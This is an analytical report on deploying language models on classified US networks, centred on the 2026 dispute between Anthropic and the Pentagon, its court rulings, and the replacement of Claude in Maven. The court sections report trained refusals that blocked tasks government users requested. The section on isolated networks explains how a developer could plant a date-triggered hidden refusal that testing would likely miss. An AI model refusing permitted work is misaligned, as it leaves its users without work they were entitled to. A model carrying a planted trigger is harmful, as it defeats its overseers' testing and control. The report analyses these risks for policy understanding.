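| May 2024 | GPT-4 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Top Secret network, accreditation pending | Announced | Manson; DefenseScoop |
| June 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet | AWS GovCloud and Amazon's intelligence community marketplace | Not given | Announced | Anthropic |
| November 4, 2024 | Llama | Palantir, as one of Meta's partners | Not given | Announced | Clegg |
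| November 4, 2024 | Defense Llama | Scale AI's Donovan | Classified, networks not named | Reported in use | DefenseScoop |
| November 7, 2024 | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Palantir's AIP on AWS | IL6 | Announced, in an authorized environment | Palantir |
| January 2025 | OpenAI models | Azure OpenAI | Top Secret | Authorized | Microsoft |
| February 2025 | OpenAI models | Azure OpenAI | IL6 | Authorized | Microsoft |
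| From March 2025 | Claude Gov | Partner platforms, not named | Classified, according to Anthropic | Reported in use | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; Anthropic |
| April 17, 2025 | Claude application | FedStart on Google Cloud | FedRAMP High and IL5, both planned | Announced | Palantir |
| May 23, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | Authorized | AWS |
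| July 2025 | Claude | Palantir | Classified, level not given | Reported in use | Anthropic |
| July 14, 2025 | Models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Direct agreements with the Pentagon | Not given | Announced | CDAO |
| July 14, 2025 | Models not named | Maven Smart System, Advana and Ask Sage | Not given | Announced | CDAO |
| August 12, 2025 | Claude for Government | FedStart on Google Cloud | FedRAMP High | Authorized | Anthropic |
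| September 2025 | Llama | SOFChat | Not given | Reported in use | Meta |
| September 2025 | Llama-based model | EdgeRunner AI, on laptops | Not given | Announced | Meta |
| September 2025 | Llama | Lockheed Martin's AI Factory | Not given | Reported in use | Meta |

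## 2026: the dispute over who controls a model inside a classified network

Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon left open what the military could use Claude for. Within months the two sides were arguing over Anthropic's remaining restrictions, and by March 2026 they were in court. The judges had to consider how much control a developer keeps over a model after someone else installs it on a closed network, a question that the accreditation of Palantir's environment had only partly answered.

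### "All lawful uses"

In fall 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses," according to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits. The clause would also cover the department's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

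Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. According to the title of the relevant passage, which Lin quoted, "Hard-Nosed Realism" would replace "Utopian Idealism."

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases,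 and failure modes." Anthropic also told the court that giving up these limits would contradict its "deeply held values."

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to WFMD, a regional news outlet. He also said it did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restrictions on these uses would have blocked little that the military wanted to do at the time. But someone would still have had to decide what counts as mass surveillance and how much human involvement is enough, and neither side wanted to leave that to the other.

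A military operation overseas added to the mistrust. Michael said in a sworn declaration that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a company that supplied operational software to the department, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that Anthropic put press accounts in the court record identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

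Lin's order names neither the operation nor the software company. Palantir fits the description because the military could use Claude through Palantir's software on Secret networks. But these accounts do not establish what Claude did in the raid. Both summarizing reports for the planners and helping to choose a landing site would count as use in the operation.

The executive's remark is just as unclear. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the operation's legality or its morality. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designations that the company had no objection to it.

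### The two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and its contractors' defense work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as both a security risk and essential to the military.

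Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and others six months to make the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

The formal determinations followed on March 3, under two different laws. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It filed one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, where a company excluded under the newer law can seek review, according to Lawfare. The other, before Lin in California, challenged the designation under the older law and the orders by Trump and Hegseth.

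| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | National Defense Authorization Act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging an information technology product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating it |
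| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on September 25, 2026 |

The difference in wording between the two laws was decisive. Congress passed the older law after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. Lawfare described that law's verbs, such as "subvert," as "espionage verbs." The newer law includes the broader word "manipulate," which could describe much of what a developer does when it trains a model.

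### What a developer can do to a model on an isolated network

Anthropic has the most control before it delivers a model. It chooses the training material and decides which requests the model should refuse. A trained refusal is part of the weights, so it works on a closed network without help from Anthropic.

Anthropic gives up control of a model when it gives the model to the department or one of the department's main contractors, according to sworn declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The cloud company and the department test the model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback. The department decides whether to approve the model for use.

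Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot fix the model with a small update, as a company might fix an ordinary program. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department tests and approves before anyone installs it.

Both declarations came from a company with a great deal to lose, but the rules for Secret systems make them credible. If Anthropic could access Palantir's closed environment and turn Claude off, the environment would violate the conditions of its authorization. Accreditation is a good way to establish whether such access exists, because an assessor can look for outside connections and check who has an administrator's account.

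Anthropic can enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems only through a contract, unlike on its own commercial service. If an office used Claude to build files on thousands of Americans, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told the company.

A developer can still affect a closed network without connecting to it. It can decline to supply the next model, in which case the old copy would keep running but gradually fall behind the versions available elsewhere. It can also stop answering the host's technical questions, or go to court over a breach of contract. None of these would interrupt an operation in progress.

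More seriously, a developer could in principle use training to plant a hidden behavior of the kind the Pentagon's security guide warns about, such as refusing to answer once a certain date appears in the input. The behavior would need no outside signal, and the usual security checks would probably miss it. Nobody in either lawsuit appears to have produced evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to.

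Trained refusals are also a crude way to enforce Anthropic's two restrictions. An office that asks Claude to match license plates to home addresses might be looking for a stolen truck or tracking people who attended a protest, and the request could look identical in either case. Training Claude to refuse all such requests would hinder legitimate work, but training it to answer them would do little to prevent surveillance. This helps explain why Anthropic wanted the limits in its contract even though it could not watch for violations.

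### The government's first claim and its later concession

The government originally based its argument on a kind of control that Anthropic denied having. Michael's four-page memorandum, written on March 2, was the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed someone had crossed one of its red lines. He called the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

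Michael also warned of "drift," in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic replied that an installed model does not change. Both statements can be partly right, because a model with fixed weights may still become less useful as the world changes. For example, if an army adopts a new kind of drone after Claude's training ends, Claude may misidentify it in reports. This kind of drift happens without any action by Anthropic and affects every developer's models.

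In a declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern." They were now concerned that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it.

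The change matters because attacks on a running model and on a future one call for different safeguards. If Anthropic could shut Claude off remotely, the department would have good reason to remove it immediately. But the department decides when to install a new model, so it could keep the version it had already tested while it considered its options. That version would become outdated, which might be tolerable for a few months but not for years.

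Lin also recorded the government's concession that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The government agreed that outsiders cannot fully determine how any such model will behave by examining it, but not that Claude was safe. The same doubt applies to any model the Pentagon might choose as a replacement. The government's only remaining reason for treating Claude differently was its distrust of Anthropic, which it argued was justified.

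### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, argued for them in emails and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin concluded that a stubborn negotiating position did not give the government a reasonable basis to fear sabotage.

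The government replied that courts should defer to its special expertise in predicting supply chain risks. Lin accepted that she owed it deference on national security but found nothing specific to defer to. The department had begun auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or accidental intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. It also offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss a weakness introduced by Anthropic.

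This is a good answer to the case the government presented, but it does not prove that the tests would catch everything. Tests can readily show whether Claude refuses to discuss munitions, but they give much weaker assurance that it has no planted response to a phrase no tester thought to enter. The government's technical case might have been stronger if its experts had explained that limit, though the limit would have applied equally to other developers' models.

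Lin relied partly on the department's past approvals. She noted that, while the restrictions were in place, it had cleared Anthropic's facility for Top Secret work and, in her words, had granted Claude authorization at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The department had documented no supply chain concern about the company before March 2. This history suggests that officials were not worried about Anthropic, but the authorizations are weaker evidence of that than Lin implied. They cover cloud services, whose assessors have little reason to object to a model developer's terms. The facility clearance is better evidence because the department had investigated the company itself.

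The department had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which measures the department considered. Hegseth stated that none was available but did not discuss any alternatives, such as keeping the approved version of Claude while refusing new versions.

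Lin concluded that the government's real aim was to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that this violated the First Amendment. She noted that Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and that Michael had cited its statements to the press in his memorandum as a reason for the higher risk. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage a war. The government was also talking to Anthropic that spring about using the company's new model, Mythos, in cybersecurity.

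The government argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin did not accept this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm and the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

Anthropic also won its claim that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond before acting. Lin reasoned that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access if anyone had shown it the memorandum. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's broad claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no final action.

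Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The department could still choose another supplier through the ordinary procurement rules.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the court wrote that the department had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations." In their announcements that year, the companies had said only that Claude was available. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company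 against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

Lin had already blocked the other designation. As a result, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work, MeriTalk reported.

At the hearing on May 19, the judges discussed how predictable a model's behavior is. Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded by the time of Lin's ruling that other companies' models also fit that description, so it justifies caution about language models in general but doesn't explain why the military should exclude Claude in particular.

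In the majority opinion of September 25, Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision and gave a reason more specific to Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, that Katsas started from Anthropic's own statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop the model from performing certain tasks. Training a model to refuse requests changes how it works, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating it. RedState reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk.

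Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should be read together with "sabotage" and "maliciously," and so covered only hostile acts. The majority disagreed because it did not think the word always implies a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions," but held that the law depends on what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive.

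The majority also relied on Claude's record. Claude's built-in restrictions had already prevented it from doing some tasks government users requested, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The disagreement over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as expected. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contract through training, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage."

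Lin had found that Anthropic was "incapable" of enforcing its usage policy through technology, while the majority feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design." The two statements are largely compatible because they mostly concern different versions of Claude. Anthropic cannot enforce its policy against a copy that is already running on a Secret network, because an installed model does not change. It can build refusals into the next version, which the department would then have to find in testing, so the majority's fear makes the most sense if it is about that version.

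The evidence of past refusals is weaker than it first appears, at least on the facts Lin described. In California, the government repeatedly raised refusals at the CDC, which was using the commercial Claude, not the military's Claude Gov. The CDC's experience does show that a developer's choices can accidentally disrupt government work, but it also shows that Anthropic removed a restriction when an agency needed it to.

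The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, regardless of what the company had said about AI policy, and that the department had promptly given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because her case involved a law about adversaries.

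Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being called a national security threat.

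Her objection is strong because developers train nearly all commercial models to refuse some requests. If any such training is manipulation, the Pentagon could apply the law to a developer whose model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. The majority would presumably answer that the secretary must still find a significant risk and show that the exclusion is necessary. That answer leaves the definition very broad and relies on the secretary's judgment to limit it.

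### Whether a supplier may set the limits

The government's best argument, which applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, is that commanders plan operations around equipment that behaves as expected. If Claude helps to sort incoming warnings and declines to process one because it resembles a forbidden use, the delay could lead to deaths. Commanders also answer to civilian leaders and Congress, while a software company answers mainly to its owners and customers.

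As an example of what he feared, Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call the company "in real time" to seek an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. She described the remark as an offer to allow exceptions, which the company may have intended as a concession. But even a generous procedure for exceptions would be of little use to an officer who had ten minutes to decide and had to wait for the company's lawyers.

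Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche had said in April that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems.

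Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. It had tested Claude and concluded that the model was not reliable enough to decide whom to kill. An aircraft engine maker similarly tells its customers the temperatures at which an engine may fail, and this is not considered a veto over military operations. The department did not have to believe Anthropic, but a supplier that kept quiet about such a weakness would be much more dangerous than one that put it in the contract.

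The argument is weaker for surveillance. Claude may already be quite good at combining records about people, and Anthropic objected partly because it thought the law gave Americans too little protection. That is a reasonable political view, and many Americans may share it. But the government could fairly reply that Congress and the courts should correct the law, rather than a contractor through its terms of service.

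Anthropic could answer that it was not imposing its view on anyone, because the Pentagon was free to buy a different model. The Pentagon's freedom to switch is also the best argument against the designations. Lawfare wrote that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic, required "all lawful uses" from the next supplier, and moved its systems over. The government said ordinary procurement powers would not cover Anthropic's work as a subcontractor, such as when Palantir supplies Claude as part of its own product. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem and that existing rules seem to offer ways to handle it.

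Accreditation did little to help either side in this disagreement. Claude had been running on accredited systems for more than a year, and the authorizations were useful evidence that Anthropic could not access it there. But they did not record which tasks Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse, how a future version would differ, or whether the contract allowed a particular operation. An authorizing official could have asked for a written list of the refusals and tested the model against it before signing. This would have reduced uncertainty about Claude's behavior, though the two sides would still have disagreed about who should write the list.

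### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or "en banc," before all the court's active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor," according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reported Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

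Anthropic also argued in its petition that Hegseth had bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a response, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The majority had treated the procedural failings as harmless because a proper procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The history of the remote access claim casts doubt on that reasoning. Michael stopped making the claim within a week of his first declaration, so an earlier exchange with Anthropic might have removed it from the case before Hegseth decided, though he might still have designated the company for refusing his terms.

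The due process objection may have the best chance with the other judges. In August, in a case that Lin cited, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have warned the technology company Hesai before labeling it a Chinese military company. Anthropic can argue that an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance deserved a warning too. The government can reply that Hegseth had found an urgent national security need to act under § 4713, though Lin found no such urgency in the case before her.

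Leon Panetta, a former director of the Central Intelligence Agency, and other former security officials supported Anthropic, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI. Catholic theologians also backed the company, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI in arguing against the company.

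The government filed its opposition to rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is easier to defend if § 4713 applies only to suppliers in unusual disputes with the Pentagon than if the majority's definition covers every developer that trains a model to refuse requests, as Henderson's dissent suggests.

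Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision by then. Meanwhile, the September ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and its contractors' defense work.

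## 2026: replacing Claude in Palantir's military software

The Pentagon began removing Claude while both lawsuits were pending. It had six months from February 27 to finish, and much of the work was in the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-run platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

### Claude's place in Maven

Maven combines satellite images, drone footage and other data so analysts can search and organize it. People familiar with the system told the BBC that the data then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. A person who had seen a Palantir demonstration said officials also frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

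On March 4, 2026, Reuters reported that Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows "built using Anthropic's Claude code." The prompts are standing instructions that Maven sends to the model, and a workflow is a fixed series of steps, each using the result of the one before. One of the two people who described the system to Reuters said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not determine how long that would take. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies had a potential value of more than $1 billion.

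The phrase "Claude code" is ambiguous because Anthropic also sells a programming tool called Claude Code, and software that engineers write with it does not necessarily need Claude to run. But Palantir would have little need to replace Claude with another model unless Claude was working inside Maven, and the BBC's sources described it doing so.

Senior officials apparently learned late how much they depended on Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, described a moment when defense leaders realized how indispensable the company was and what losing it could mean (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). In September he said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

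### Why a different model needs different software

Palantir has not published Maven's workflows, but a hypothetical one shows why replacing Claude takes work. Suppose the software sends Claude the day's reports with a prompt to list enemy air-defense sites. A mapping program plots the sites, and Claude then writes a one-page brief about them.

Engineers usually word prompts by trial and error. If Claude tended to leave out the time of each sighting, they might have added a sentence telling it to include the time. A different model might have included the times anyway, and the extra sentence might lead it to make up a time when a report gives none. Nobody can tell from reading the prompt which sentences the new model needs, so the engineers have to test the prompt on examples and adjust it again.

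The mapping program also needs the list in a particular form, perhaps a grid reference followed by the model's confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If the new model writes "high confidence" instead of a number, the program stops, and an engineer can probably fix the fault in an afternoon. It is worse if the new model gives a number in the right form but is correct less often than Claude was at the same number. If the workflow plots every site rated above 0.75, more wrong sites will appear on the map, and the software will report no error.

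Refusals can cause similar problems. Anthropic had made its Claude Gov models less likely to refuse to work with classified documents, so a replacement might decline requests that Claude Gov accepted. The workflow might then insert the refusal message into the brief, which somebody would notice, or leave out one of the sites without warning. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, the evaluation firm Vals AI found large differences between models shown the same battlefield images, so engineers cannot assume that two developers' models will behave alike.

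All of this requires new tests, and the engineers need to know how well Claude did on the same cases. If nobody measured Claude's errors while it was in service, the engineers can't tell whether the new model is worse than Claude, even if they measure how often the new model is wrong.

Replacing Claude also requires getting the new model onto the closed network. Claude had run on Amazon's computers in Palantir's Secret-level environment, while OpenAI's models were authorized for Secret data in Microsoft's cloud. To use OpenAI's models in Maven, Palantir would have needed either an approved copy on the computers it already used or an approved connection to Microsoft's cloud. In March, Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms but that some of them still had to prepare their infrastructure for classified work, SecurityWeek reported.

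### The phase-out during the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after the six-month deadline was set. The military therefore had to replace Claude while fighting a war with systems that contained it. WTOP's *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026) described Claude as deeply embedded in classified systems, including some used in the war.

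Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed on March 12 that the Pentagon had not yet phased out Claude and that Palantir's products were still integrated with it. TradingPedia's *Palantir Maintains AI Ties to Anthropic Despite Pentagon Flag* (2026) carried his remarks and cited an earlier CNBC report that Claude was supporting the war. Microsoft asked for a pause in the ban to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026).

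These reports establish fairly well that the military used Claude during the war, but give little detail about how. Reuters could not determine in early March whether the military had used Maven in the strikes on Iran. The BBC's sources later mentioned research, analysis, intelligence gathering and "military operations against Iran," without connecting Claude to a particular strike. That description could fit either summarizing intercepted messages or proposing targets.

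In early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, the department started testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, to see which ones 25 "power users" favored. Tech Times reported this in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Experienced users can quickly tell whether a model is slow or awkward, but they are less reliable judges of accuracy, because a fluent summary with a wrong location may read better than a clumsy but correct one.

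On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said all the work in Maven or with Palantir had moved "months ago" and that the rest would move by the end of the month. The six-month deadline had passed two weeks earlier, and the 180 days that the department's chief information officer had allowed in March had also ended.

Multiple people, including former defense officials and contractors, told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude widely the week before October 5. One of them said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute. When the BBC asked about this, the Pentagon replied on Monday, October 5, that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products." A spokesperson repeated this to MeriTalk.

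The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. By Michael's schedule, a tenth of the work still had to move in September, so some staff could have been using Claude until the last days of the month, and the Pentagon's statement of October 5 could still have been true when it was made. The accounts are harder to reconcile on Maven. Several of the BBC's sources described Claude's use through Maven, but Michael said that use had ended months before. The sources may have been describing the spring, or Palantir may have moved the main workflows while some users kept access to Claude. Michael was in a position to know, but he had an interest in showing that the order had worked. The BBC's sources included contractors who worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, and several of them spoke anonymously. The system's logs should record which model answered each request, so the department could use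 them to settle the question.

Michael gave a narrower answer on November 20, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, adding that the department did not use it for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do (reproduced in Freedom Bunker, 2026). His answer allows for uses that the October statement appeared to rule out. Cybersecurity may be one, because Michael had told CNBC in May that Mythos, which is good at finding and repairing software weaknesses, was a "separate national security moment." There were also reports that month that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos. Michael could have simply said no, but a spoken answer is not strong evidence that such uses continued.

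In the same interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. In the winter, the two sides had argued only over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He may have meant the general policy that applies to contractors without a special agreement, since he then mentioned the companies that support the department.

### The successor models and their terms

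The Pentagon announced the replacements on May 1. Its release, published under the name War Department, lists agreements with SpaceX (the parent company of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the first version listed seven companies and that Oracle joined a few hours later.

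All eight agreements cover Impact Level 6, for Secret data, and "Impact Level 7." DISA's published scale stops at 6, and Breaking Defense describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. According to the release, the companies "will provide resources" to deploy their products at both levels, but the department did not announce that day that DISA had authorized any of their services. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose deployment dates or payments.

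OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already available in the department for military scenarios, and the agreements extended them to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

The Pentagon's release does not mention Palantir, but later statements connect some of the companies to it. Michael said in September that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS on October 11 that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). In June, Palantir had announced its own software for running Nemotron, which government agencies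 could use to deploy and control open models in their own environments (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*).

| Company | What it brings | Evidence that it runs through Palantir |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | Michael described Maven users' opinions of ChatGPT (Vincent) |
| SpaceX | xAI's Grok models | Michael described Maven users' opinions of Grok (Vincent) |
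| Google | Gemini models | Sankar named Google among the Pentagon's current suppliers but did not tie it to Maven (Stan) |
| Nvidia | Nemotron open-weight models, and chips | Palantir sells agencies software for running Nemotron (Edwards); whether Maven uses it is unclear |
| Reflection | A start-up backed by Nvidia | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Classified clouds, including one that hosts OpenAI's models | The two companies announced in 2024 that Palantir's products would run there |
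| Amazon Web Services | Classified clouds | It hosts the Secret-level Palantir environment that held Claude |
| Oracle | Cloud services | Not stated |

The evidence is best for OpenAI and xAI, but it consists only of Michael's summary of what users thought, and he was defending the decision to drop Claude. Users may also have been comparing a recent ChatGPT model with an older Claude, because Michael referred to "newer versions" of ChatGPT, and a department that was removing Claude had little reason to install the newest Claude in Maven.

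The Pentagon described the permitted uses as "lawful operational use," and Oracle (2026) wrote in its announcement that the military would use its products "for lawful use." Both phrases resemble the clause that Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions.

In principles published on July 8, OpenAI wrote that its contracts with the Pentagon prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two limits closely resemble the ones that Anthropic would not give up. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon agreed to much of what it had rejected from Anthropic.

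An outsider cannot tell whether the two companies asked for the same thing without the wording of both contracts. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" would place no new limits on the Pentagon if it covered only what the law already forbids, but it could restrict the department considerably if it also covered the lawful bulk purchase of location data. It also matters whether OpenAI or the department decides that a use is prohibited.

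### How replaceable Claude was

Sankar told CBS that Claude had "already been replaced," with no operational impact. A week earlier, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former defense official, had told the BBC that the time the Pentagon took to remove Claude showed that such models "are not just plug and play," and that removing them once they are integrated can be painful.

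Sankar and Kahn could both be right, because Sankar was talking about the effect on operations and Kahn about the work of removing Claude. Palantir's engineers could have spent a difficult summer rewriting prompts while analysts saw no change except the model's name in a menu.

Palantir profits if customers believe its software lets them change models easily, and Sankar said in the same interview that this ability had been driving the company's commercial growth. He offered no measurements. "No operational impact" could mean that Maven never went down, which is quite a low standard, or that analysts worked as quickly and accurately as before, which would be much harder to show.

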